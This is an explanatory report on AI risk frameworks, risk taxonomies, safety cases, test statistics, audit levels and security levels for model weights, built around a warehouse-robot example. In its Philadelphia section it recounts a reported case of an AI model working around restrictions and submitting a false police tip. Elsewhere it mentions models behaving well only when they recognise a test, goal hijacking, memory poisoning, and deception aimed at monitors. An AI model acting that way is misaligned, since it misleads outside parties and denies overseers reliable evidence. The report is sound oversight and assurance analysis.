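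TC260 grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, its capability, and its scale of use, and it matches countermeasures to the grade. These grading principles first appeared in the 2025 edition, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Scale can change while the product stays the same. If the integrator sells ten robots and then ten thousand, a fault in the shared planner becomes a much larger problem. The operator of a single warehouse may not know how many others use that planner, so the grade depends on information that only the developer or integrator has.

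Agents are the main addition in 2026. They have their own appendix, a risk management framework within the framework, which takes up nine pages in the Chinese text against three for the grading principles. The main text divides their risks into four kinds:

- misuse of identity and permissions, for example when an agent has more access than its task needs
- faulty reasoning and planning, including goals that an attacker has hijacked
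- tools that an attacker has tampered with, or that return corrupted data
- memory that is distorted, polluted or stolen.

This list makes the framework more useful to someone building an agent today but ties it more closely to current designs. TC260 describes agents' long-term memory as "vector" memory, which stores text as lists of numbers. An agent that kept its notes in ordinary files would face the same dangers but fall outside the wording. The framework also depends on its jurisdiction. Its hazards include outputting illegal information, which varies with the country's law, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. TC260 needed three editions in three years to keep its list of hazards current, whereas NIST's more abstract outcomes lasted almost four years before a draft replacement appeared.

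The framework is guidance, and companies can lawfully ignore it. But in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He also expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. If regulators do measure companies against it, Chinese companies have a stronger reason to read it than its legal status suggests.

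### From a general framework to a particular robot

Neither framework is specific enough to tell the integrator what to build. Profiles, control catalogues and overlays supply more of the detail.

A profile selects from a general framework and adapts it to one sector, technology or use. It is looser than a Common Criteria Protection Profile, which a laboratory can test a product against. NIST added a profile for generative AI to its AI framework in 2024, as Cybersecurity Dive notes. The profile covers 12 risks, such as invented facts, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them, each linked to one of the framework's subcategories.

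In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of another profile, which adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, after consulting a group of more than 6,500 people. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft applies three AI topics to the outcomes of the existing framework. In effect, a security team goes through outcomes it already knows and asks how AI changes each one, both for the systems it must protect and for the attackers it faces.

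Profiles can also build on other profiles. NIST has one for manufacturing and is drafting another for semiconductor manufacturing. In the second public draft, from December 2026, NIST (2026) had to clarify how the two relate and stress that the new one is voluntary. A chipmaker that uses AI could end up consulting a general framework and three profiles of it.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a general catalogue of controls for threats that include hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI systems by writing overlays, which can add controls, remove controls or fill in details. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is specific to AI and has 243 controls in 18 groups.

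The integrator might start with the framework outcome that only authorised people and programs can command the robot. It could then choose the catalogue's least privilege control, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. An overlay for agents might add that a planner can request moves but cannot change safety limits. The integrator would then give the planner an account that can send routes to the motion controller but cannot alter the maximum speed. Each step makes the requirement easier to check and ties it more closely to a particular implementation.

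### Why a matched row does not prove equivalence

A company that follows several frameworks can reduce repeated work by using a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST calls such links "informative references", and in August 2026 it finished a guide to them, *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The guide includes examples of AI tools that can help people work with the links, provided people keep evaluating the tools.

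Many crosswalks only put two requirements side by side, which can lead readers to treat them as equal. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy controls, has a more careful crosswalk for NIST's AI framework. It uses set theory to describe how the requirements in each pair are related. If A and B are the sets of things needed to meet two requirements, A may equal B, lie wholly inside B, contain B, overlap with B, or have nothing in common with B.

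The first Govern category, for example, requires that an organisation's policies and practices for AI risk be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) matches this with a control called GOV-02, which concerns publishing cybersecurity and data protection documents. Both requirements call for written policies, but a company could publish such documents without mentioning AI, so meeting one requirement does not entail meeting the other. The Secure Controls Framework's 2026 edition accordingly labels the pair "intersects with" and scores the relationship's strength at 8. The score is a mapper's judgement and does not measure how much of the work a company has done.

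The same NIST category is a "subset of" another control, AAT-01, with a strength of 10. According to the mapper, a company that fully meets AAT-01 also meets the NIST category, but the reverse does not follow because AAT-01 requires more. A reader who looks only at the strength score could get the direction wrong.

Errors grow when people join crosswalks. Suppose requirement A calls for an AI policy and staff training, B for staff training and incident drills, and C for incident drills and backups. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. A company that linked A to C through B would wrongly conclude that meeting A counts towards meeting C.

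Even requirements with identical wording can call for different evidence. Under NIST's framework, a company can judge for itself whether its policies work, while an auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 forms an independent view. A crosswalk is a good way to find evidence that might help meet both requirements, but somebody still has to read them and work out what that evidence doesn't cover.

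### Five domains and their rivals

The five categories of risk in the warehouse example (technical, organisational, human, regulatory and physical) roughly follow the expertise needed to reduce each risk. Model engineers can investigate a bad route, managers can assign someone to retest, human-factors specialists can redesign a dull approval screen, lawyers can settle who must hold the documents, and machine-safety engineers can limit the force of a collision. This division helps a company decide whom to call, but serious incidents usually require more than one kind of expertise.

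Some risks also cannot be assigned to a single machine or person. TC260 lists smart warehouses as one place where groups of robots can fail together, because of a flaw in how they coordinate or a fault that spreads from one robot to the next. Each robot could pass its own safety test, yet the fleet could still block a fire exit. Separate teams of engineers testing the planner and the brakes might both miss this problem.

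Dividing a framework by life-cycle stage, as TC260's guidelines do with development, deployment, operation and use, helps a company know when to act. This works well for products that go through each stage once. But an AI model may return to development every few weeks while the robots that depend on it stay in operation, which puts the robots in two stages at once.

Dividing a framework by actor is better for writing contracts, because it assigns every task to someone. The AI Controls Matrix takes this approach by indicating which kinds of company in the supply chain should own a control. The approach is weakest where responsibility passes from one actor to another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on an event with more than 400 participants, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users during an incident as something to clarify.

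The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT first published in 2024, divides risks by cause. They collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and coded each one by who or what caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, and placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. These figures count entries in documents, so they indicate what writers worry about rather than how often each harm happens. The repository also classifies risks by subject, because cause alone would group dissimilar risks, such as a biased hiring tool and a crashing drone.

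NIST's draft taxonomy from November 2026 is narrower and covers deliberate attacks (NIST, 2026). It sorts them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is useful for choosing defences, but the taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker.

Classifying risks by cause is most useful for prevention, but often least useful in the first hour of an incident, when nobody yet knows the cause. An organisation can combine the schemes by recording each risk's domain, stage, responsible actor and suspected cause in separate columns. It can then investigate blank cells and disagreements between columns.

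### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

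The five domains divide the case like this:

- **Technical:** the model sent false information to a real public body, and nothing in its software environment blocked the submission.
- **Organisational:** Anthropic's procedures let two months pass before the police heard about it.
- **Human:** no person stopped the tip before it went out. Companies often use agents precisely so that nobody has to approve each step.
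- **Regulatory:** it was unclear what a developer owed to an outside agency in this situation, and how soon.
- **Physical:** nothing happened. Had detectives believed the tip, they might have gone to an innocent person's door.

The case fits the other divisions less neatly. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so it was past deployment, but it was acting inside Anthropic, which was both its developer and its operator. Anthropic did not intend the tip, but the model did not send it by accident, so classifying the cause as "unintentional" describes only the company's side. Under TC260's scheme, the incident could be an inherent risk, because the model departed from expected behaviour, or an application risk, because an agent misused its access.

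A week after the disclosure, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for incidents of this kind. It contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They address the part of the Philadelphia case that angered the police, but whether a company applies them depends on what it counts as an incident.

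The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so Anthropic would not have needed a written rule against misleading the police. "Significant" is harder to apply. A false lead in a murder inquiry sounds significant, while a message in a spam folder does not. The difference lay in how the police handled the tip, not in anything Anthropic had done. A company that judges significance by the result will under-report near misses. Judging by what could plausibly have happened would avoid this, but it would also produce more reports.

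The guidance leaves another gap because it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents on long tasks with little supervision. A company might reasonably doubt that a model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, qualifies, even though a weak model can fill in a web form as well as a strong one.

"Uninstructed" also excludes actions that an adversary directed. If hidden text on a web page had tricked the model into sending the tip, the police department would have received the same false message, but the event would have been a security attack, not a control incident. Until investigators know which it was, the security team may wait for the model team to explain the behaviour while the model team waits for evidence of an intruder. It is better to have a single procedure for stopping the agent, saving the logs and warning outsiders, and to determine the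 cause afterwards.

The police department is the hardest party to place because it did not develop, deploy or use the model, so it falls outside the three roles that NIST's workshop report proposes to clarify. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell companies to coordinate with affected parties, and Manage 4.3, a subcategory of NIST's 2023 framework, already called for telling affected communities about incidents. But both provisions are voluntary, and an outsider cannot invoke them. The outsider may not even know it has been affected until the developer makes contact.

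Combining a company's separate lists of risks would solve only part of this. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on combining cybersecurity, privacy, supply-chain and AI risks so that executives can compare them in terms of money, mission and reputation. This could expose a task that two departments have each left to the other. But the guidance measures losses to the company, so it would miss the time a detective outside the company spends on a false lead. To count that time, a framework would need an outcome written for outsiders, with a named person at the company who must contact them by a set deadline.

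## How evidence supports a claim of safety or security

Anyone who relies on an incident report or a company's statement that its system is safe needs a reason to believe it. Evidence can provide that reason, but only with an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, ten thousand test runs without a failure may be good evidence for one claim about a robot but almost worthless for another.

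### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is made of five things:

- A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path".
- **Evidence** is a record that somebody else can inspect, such as test results, a circuit diagram or an incident log.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- An **assumption** is something the argument relies on but does not prove.
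- A **defeater** is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the link between them.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces this way of arguing to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday reasoning in the 1950s. Most safety arguments are inductive, so even good evidence makes the claim more probable without proving it. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the reasons for believing the claim without showing that it is false.

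Suppose the integrator wants to support the claim above for the operator's warehouse. Its argument is that the robot detects people at least 3 metres away and needs at most 2 metres to stop, and that the planner cannot cancel a stop. The robot should therefore halt with a metre to spare. Each part needs its own evidence (the figures are invented):

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
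|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a standing person at least 3 metres away | 10,000 trials with dummies | Staff clean the sensors every shift | The dummies wore bright vests, but the night shift wears dark jackets |
| The robot then stops within 2 metres | 300 braking tests at top speed with the heaviest permitted load | The floor is dry | A robot of the same model slid 2.4 metres at another site |
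| The planner cannot cancel a stop | An inspection of the circuit, and tests in which the planner demands full speed during a stop | Nobody has altered the motion controller's software | A maintenance mode lets technicians switch the stop off |

The 2.4-metre slide is a rebutting defeater. If the floor at the other site was wet, the operator knows how much depends on keeping its own floor dry. If it was dry, the second part of the claim is false. The dark jackets are an undercutting defeater, because the sensors may detect them but nobody has checked. The integrator can run more trials, the operator can require everyone to wear a vest, or the two can narrow the claim to people in bright clothing.

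A sound safety case supports only its stated claim. Suppose the claim is that a robot will not hit a worker who is standing in its path as it approaches. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the robot will hit them, but the case is still sound because its claim does not cover that situation.

Hawkins recommends separating the argument about the hazard from the confidence argument and the operational argument. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, for example that the person who ran the braking tests had calibrated the equipment. An operational argument covers what the operator must do, such as cleaning the sensors. When engineers mix all three, the result is often so long and rambling that readers lose track of how the system controls the hazard.

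Cases for the most capable AI models can have a similar structure. In the method that *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes, developers first describe the whole system and its setting. They then break down the abstract claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific ones, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) will not leave the server. Developers must also justify their assumptions about deployment, including those that depend on others, such as that companies with permission to retrain the model will obey the terms of service.

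### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the robot stops short of the dummy in all 10,000 trials. People could cite that record to support four claims, each harder to establish than the last.

**"We saw no failure"** is a claim about the past, and the test log may be enough to support it. But if the dummy's contact sensor registers only hard knocks, the robot could have brushed against the dummy many times without anyone noticing.

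The claim that a robot passed a test suite depends on the pass mark, which the testers should have set before testing. A pass mark of 99% would allow 100 collisions in 10,000 trials, so a reader needs to know the mark as well as the result.

The claim that matters to the people in the warehouse is that the robot will rarely fail in use. Supporting it requires a statistical inference from the trials to future encounters, and reasons to think those encounters will be like the trials.

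No number of trials can establish that a robot cannot fail, because there is always another situation that nobody has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, but only as the proof describes it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) gives such a proof for a program that scores the security of AI projects. It shows, among other things, that strengthening a project's defences can never make an attack look easier in the program's output. The proof covers every permitted input to the program, but it does not establish that any of the projects is secure.

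### The zero-failure bound

Statisticians have a simple way to get from "no failures in the trials" to "rare in use". Let p be the chance that the robot fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

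> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of about 3%, and 10,000 give about 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the robot would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what was known before the trials.

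If the operator's robots encounter a person in their path 1,000 times a day in total, three failures in 10,000 would mean about one collision every three days. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot rule out this one. The integrator would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one collision a year. The same arithmetic explains why developers of automated cars would have to drive enormous distances to prove safety by mileage alone.

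A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. After one collision in 10,000 trials, the integrator would need almost 6,000 more clean trials to bring the bound back to 3 in 10,000. This gives the integrator a motive to look for a reason to discard the failed trial, so testers should decide what counts as a valid trial before they start.

The bound depends on three assumptions, and AI systems can break all of them.

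The trials have to be independent. If the integrator tests 100 warehouse layouts 100 times each, and the planner always responds to the same layout in the same way, the integrator has run only about 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent trials. Adding robots does not help much if they all run the same planner and so share its faults.

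The trials must also represent real use. This is hard to arrange for AI because small, irrelevant details can confuse it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* gives the example of stickers on stop signs, and adds that a system also has an internal context, made up of the biases and associations in its training data. Suppose the person stands in the glare from the loading-bay door in 1% of real encounters, and no trial included glare. The 10,000 failure-free trials then put no limit on how often the robot fails in glare. If it failed every time, its overall failure rate would be at least 1%, more than 30 times the calculated bound.

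Finally, the system in use has to be the one that the integrator tested. A new planner is an obvious change, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system can change while its model stays the same, such as when a company alters the model's standing instructions, relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. They call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. After a change, the integrator has to explain why the old trials still apply or restart the trial count at n = 0.

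### When an attacker chooses the test

The zero-failure bound is of little use for security, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Suppose one crate label in a million contains wording that sends the robot into the loading bay. A test of ten thousand random labels would probably miss that wording, but an attacker who knows it can print it on every crate.

Security testers therefore search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. The number of attempts matters less than who made them, what they knew and how long they had. If three skilled people with access to the planner's standing instructions spend a month trying to misdirect the robot and fail, that is some evidence that similar attackers would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has stolen the model and can study it for a year.

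Testers can also examine the defences. Huang and colleagues score each defence from 0 to 3, using files that outsiders can inspect, such as a project's configuration and vulnerability scan results. Their program then rates how feasible various attacks are, drawing on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They stress that the ratings are not probabilities. In an experiment on five open-source projects, they raised the scores of a fixed set of defences to the maximum and ran the program again. The overall risk index for KServe, software for running AI models, fell from 198 to 184, but the worst attacks stayed as feasible as before. This matters more than the lower total because an attacker needs only one method that works. Stopping the worst attacks depended on defences outside the set.

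### When an unsafe system would pass too

Whether a passed test is strong evidence depends on how likely an unsafe system would have been to pass it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the system is safe, as judged before and after the test. For a passed test, the likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe system would pass divided by the chance that an unsafe one would.

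Suppose an assessor thinks the planner is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and that a safe planner would pass the test 99% of the time. The effect of a pass then depends on the unsafe planner:

| Chance that an unsafe planner passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the planner is safe, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% |
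| 1% | 99 | 99% |

In the top row, passing the test barely changes the assessor's estimate that the planner is safe. The test was still worth running, because a failure would have cut that estimate from 50% to about 9%, given that a safe planner fails 1% of the time and an unsafe one 10%.

An unsafe system may pass because the test is too easy, or because its developer trained it on the same questions. Recent models also often recognise tests, so a model that would misbehave in use may behave well when tested. Repeating the test does not solve this. Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise the probability that the system is safe from 50% to about 72%, but if the system recognises all ten tests in the same way, the last nine passes add almost nothing.

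The integrator can plant faults to estimate the chance that an unsafe planner passes the test. It could make 20 copies of the planner, introduce a different dangerous fault into each, and test them all. If two copies pass, the chance is roughly 10% for faults like the planted ones. The estimate doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to plant, but without some such check, a developer's list of passed tests is hard to interpret.

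Two assessors can accept the same likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether a system is safe, because they began with different odds. An assessor who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the planner is safe, and sees it pass the test in the third row, ends up about 52% confident that it is safe. To convince a skeptical assessor, a company needs tests that an unsafe system would very probably fail.

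### Levels of assurance

Some schemes grade assessments by depth so that buyers can tell a quick check from a thorough one. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, the laboratory tests the product against a description of what it should do. At levels 2 and 3, the developer also provides design information and its own test results, and at level 4 it provides the source code as well. From level 5, the developer must describe the design in increasingly formal notation, and at level 7 the evidence includes mathematical proofs about the design. Evaluators also assume a more capable attacker at higher levels.

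These levels grade how rigorously a product was developed and examined, not how much it protects against. A robot evaluated at level 5 could still be easier to misdirect than one evaluated at level 2 if its Protection Profile listed fewer threats.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for companies that develop the most capable AI models. By "frontier AI auditing" they mean that independent experts check a developer's safety and security claims, and its practices, using information that the company does not publish. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. In January 2026 they gave these rough estimates of cost and timing, with the later dates for levels 3 and 4 depending on heavy investment:

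| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an online interface, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; already possible |
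| AAL-2 | Months or more; internal documents, test logs, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
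| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. As with the Common Criteria, the level describes the examination and not its result, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

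The main difference from the Common Criteria is that the auditors look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could assess a system correctly and still misjudge the risk. A company might present its safest product while its staff use a riskier internal model. It might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards. A system can also be unsafe even if each of its components is safe.

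An AAL-1 audit of the planner's developer would be of limited use to the warehouse integrator. Brundage and colleagues give the example of AAL-1 auditors who, in three weeks of testing, found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding would not help the integrator decide whether the robot will stop for a person. The integrator also couldn't be sure that the developer had told the auditors everything, because AAL-1 auditors take the company's word for most things.

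Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would deal with configuration drift better than an annual certificate. The proposal is weakest in the top half of its scale, which depends on technology that did not exist when they wrote. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain business from audits. That is a reason to have others check the cost estimates, but not to reject the levels.

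### A trial on two real systems

Few assurance methods have been tested much. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried theirs on two systems that large organisations had built. They use "audit" for an examination of a system's results and "assurance" for one that also covers how the system was built, so what Brundage and colleagues call an audit is closer to assurance in Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues' terms.

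Their method has four steps:

1. The assessor identifies who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects.
2. The assessor interviews them about every stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents.
3. The assessor grades both the process and its outcomes at each stage, on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
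4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and an overall grade. The lowest grade is for cases in which the organisation did not give the assessor enough access.

One system tagged documents for a private company, which had abandoned it before the researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it. They learned that managers had pushed for the project largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system was a tool for allocating housing resources, which a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three users. One user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people who needed housing, but had no way to get it. Three successive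 teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge of earlier decisions had been lost.

The researchers also gave two financial services practitioners a ten-minute presentation of the method. Both thought it was sound and that professionals could easily learn it, though neither had used it.

The trial is reasonable evidence that structured interviews can reveal organisational problems. However, the tagging tool was an easy case because the project had already failed, and people who know that a project failed can usually think of reasons. Kim and colleagues also developed the grading scale partly from the tagging tool interviews, so only the housing tool came close to an independent test of the scale. They did not collect either system's data, performance records or documents, so they did not test the half of the method that deals with outcomes. They also did not interview anyone in need of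 housing.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say that a proper test would follow organisations for years to see whether they adopt the recommendations and whether their systems improve. Even a small trial gives the method more evidence than many others have. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

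### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

An assurance case starts with the conclusion its authors hope to reach, which can lead them to look for support and overlook problems. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

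Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. When officials signed it off, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel pipes ran close to hot pipes.

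Thirty years of flying is the kind of clean record that the zero-failure bound describes. It failed as evidence partly because the aircraft had changed, which is also one of the reasons the bound can fail. The aircraft was older and harder to maintain, and the air force had used it more heavily since the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s should have counted as defeaters, but people got used to them.

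Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case approach itself is flawed, not just bad examples of it. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She argued that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write safety cases, and that a regulator cannot be an expert in every kind of argument a company might make. She preferred prescriptive rules that draw on past accidents, as in civil aviation. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the criticism credible, though they reject the idea that engineers only write them once a system is finished.

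Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He recommended short documents, written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The new name alone will not change much, but maintenance engineers who have dealt with fuel leaks are less likely to leave them out of the document.

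Defeaters are a more systematic remedy. In Hawkins's method, authors look for rebutting and undercutting challenges after each level of the argument, before starting the next. Challenges found early can still influence the design. However, the same people may write both the claim and the challenges, and they may choose challenges they already know how to answer.

Independent challenge deals with that weakness. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime after Piper Alpha, replied to an earlier paper by Leveson. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously precisely because of confirmation bias. He also points out that prescriptive rules contain an unproven claim, that whoever follows them will be safe. He found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after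 adopting safety cases. But both agree that there is little rigorous evidence about whether safety cases reduce accidents. In the mailing-list discussion, Leveson warned against linking accident rates to styles of regulation, an objection that also applies to her example of aviation.

Leveson's criticism is hardest to answer on staffing, because independent challenge needs people. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. A regulator that short of staff could do little more than accept the arguments that sound best. An AI regulator in the same position might do better to set a few prescriptive rules it can enforce and save detailed cases for the systems that could do the most harm.

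Some researchers want software to keep the case up to date. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes recording each safety result in machine-readable form, with the exact version of the model or data it applies to, the test conditions and a link to the test logs. When engineers change a component, the software works out which results still hold and can block a release that breaks the company's safety policy. Zhao built a prototype that does this.

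Combining results correctly is harder than storing them, and even a cautious rule can overstate how well a combined system performs. Zhao suggests that if two image-recognition models score 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy under attack, a cautious rule might give the pair the lower score. If the pair works only when both models are right, and they fail on different images, then the first fails on 20% of images and the second on another 40%. The pair succeeds on only 40%, so the rule's score of 0.6 is too high by half.

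An automatic block would still be useful for the warehouse robot, because the operator had not assigned anyone to retest it after an update. The software could hold back a new planner until someone had repeated the trials. But it would check only the conditions that people had written into it, and those would not include dark jackets until someone noticed that the night shift wears them.

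## Technical risk in models and systems

Technical risk is the risk of harm from how an AI model, or the software and hardware around it, behaves, fails or responds to attack. For example, a warehouse robot's planner could choose a dangerous route because of something it learned in training, which is a risk in the model. It could also choose one because somebody gave it an outdated map, or drive the robot too fast because its account lets it raise the speed limit. Those are risks in the system, meaning the data, tools, permissions and computers that a company connects to the model.

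The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. If a model writes a mistaken command in a chat window, it does no damage, but if it can run that command from an administrator's account, it could delete a database. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both cases. Even a well-behaved model is a risk if a thief can copy it from a badly configured server.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

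Theft of model weights is a useful example because both general and very specific requirements exist for preventing it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, set out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level specifies an attacker, and a system reaches the level if it can probably stop that attacker. RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts consider the minimum. The table includes a few of them:

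| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures in the benchmark | Testing in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption of at least 128 bits; a log of who opens the weights | The company's own staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Encryption of at least 256 bits; weights only on servers, never on laptops | An accredited outside organisation tries to break in |
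| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult | A well-funded elite team gets the design and code, and also tests what insiders could do |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Testers keep trying to extract the weights, by hand and automatically |
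| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use | Staff search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by ability. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and scored each one's feasibility for each class from 1 to 5. They generally put the defence against an attack into the benchmark for the weakest class that scored above 1. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for state hackers, so a company worried only about criminals may never have considered them. The researchers then revised the benchmarks with the experts, partly to add redundancy. The SL3 benchmark requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

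The definitions of the levels pass the substitution test, because "stop a criminal syndicate" makes sense however a company stores its weights. The benchmarks are more prescriptive. RAND's researchers wanted concrete lists because companies that define their own security needs can reach very different conclusions, and those differences matter more when a theft would endanger the public. But they describe the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expect security teams to adapt them.

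### What would show that a company has reached a level

A company that claims to meet RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) could mean that it has adopted the measures RAND lists or that it could stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. These two meanings are easy to confuse. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers from an organisation that tests AI models, requires the "RAND SL3 security goal" for models with dangerous hacking skills and "RAND SL3 standards" for models that could help make biological weapons.

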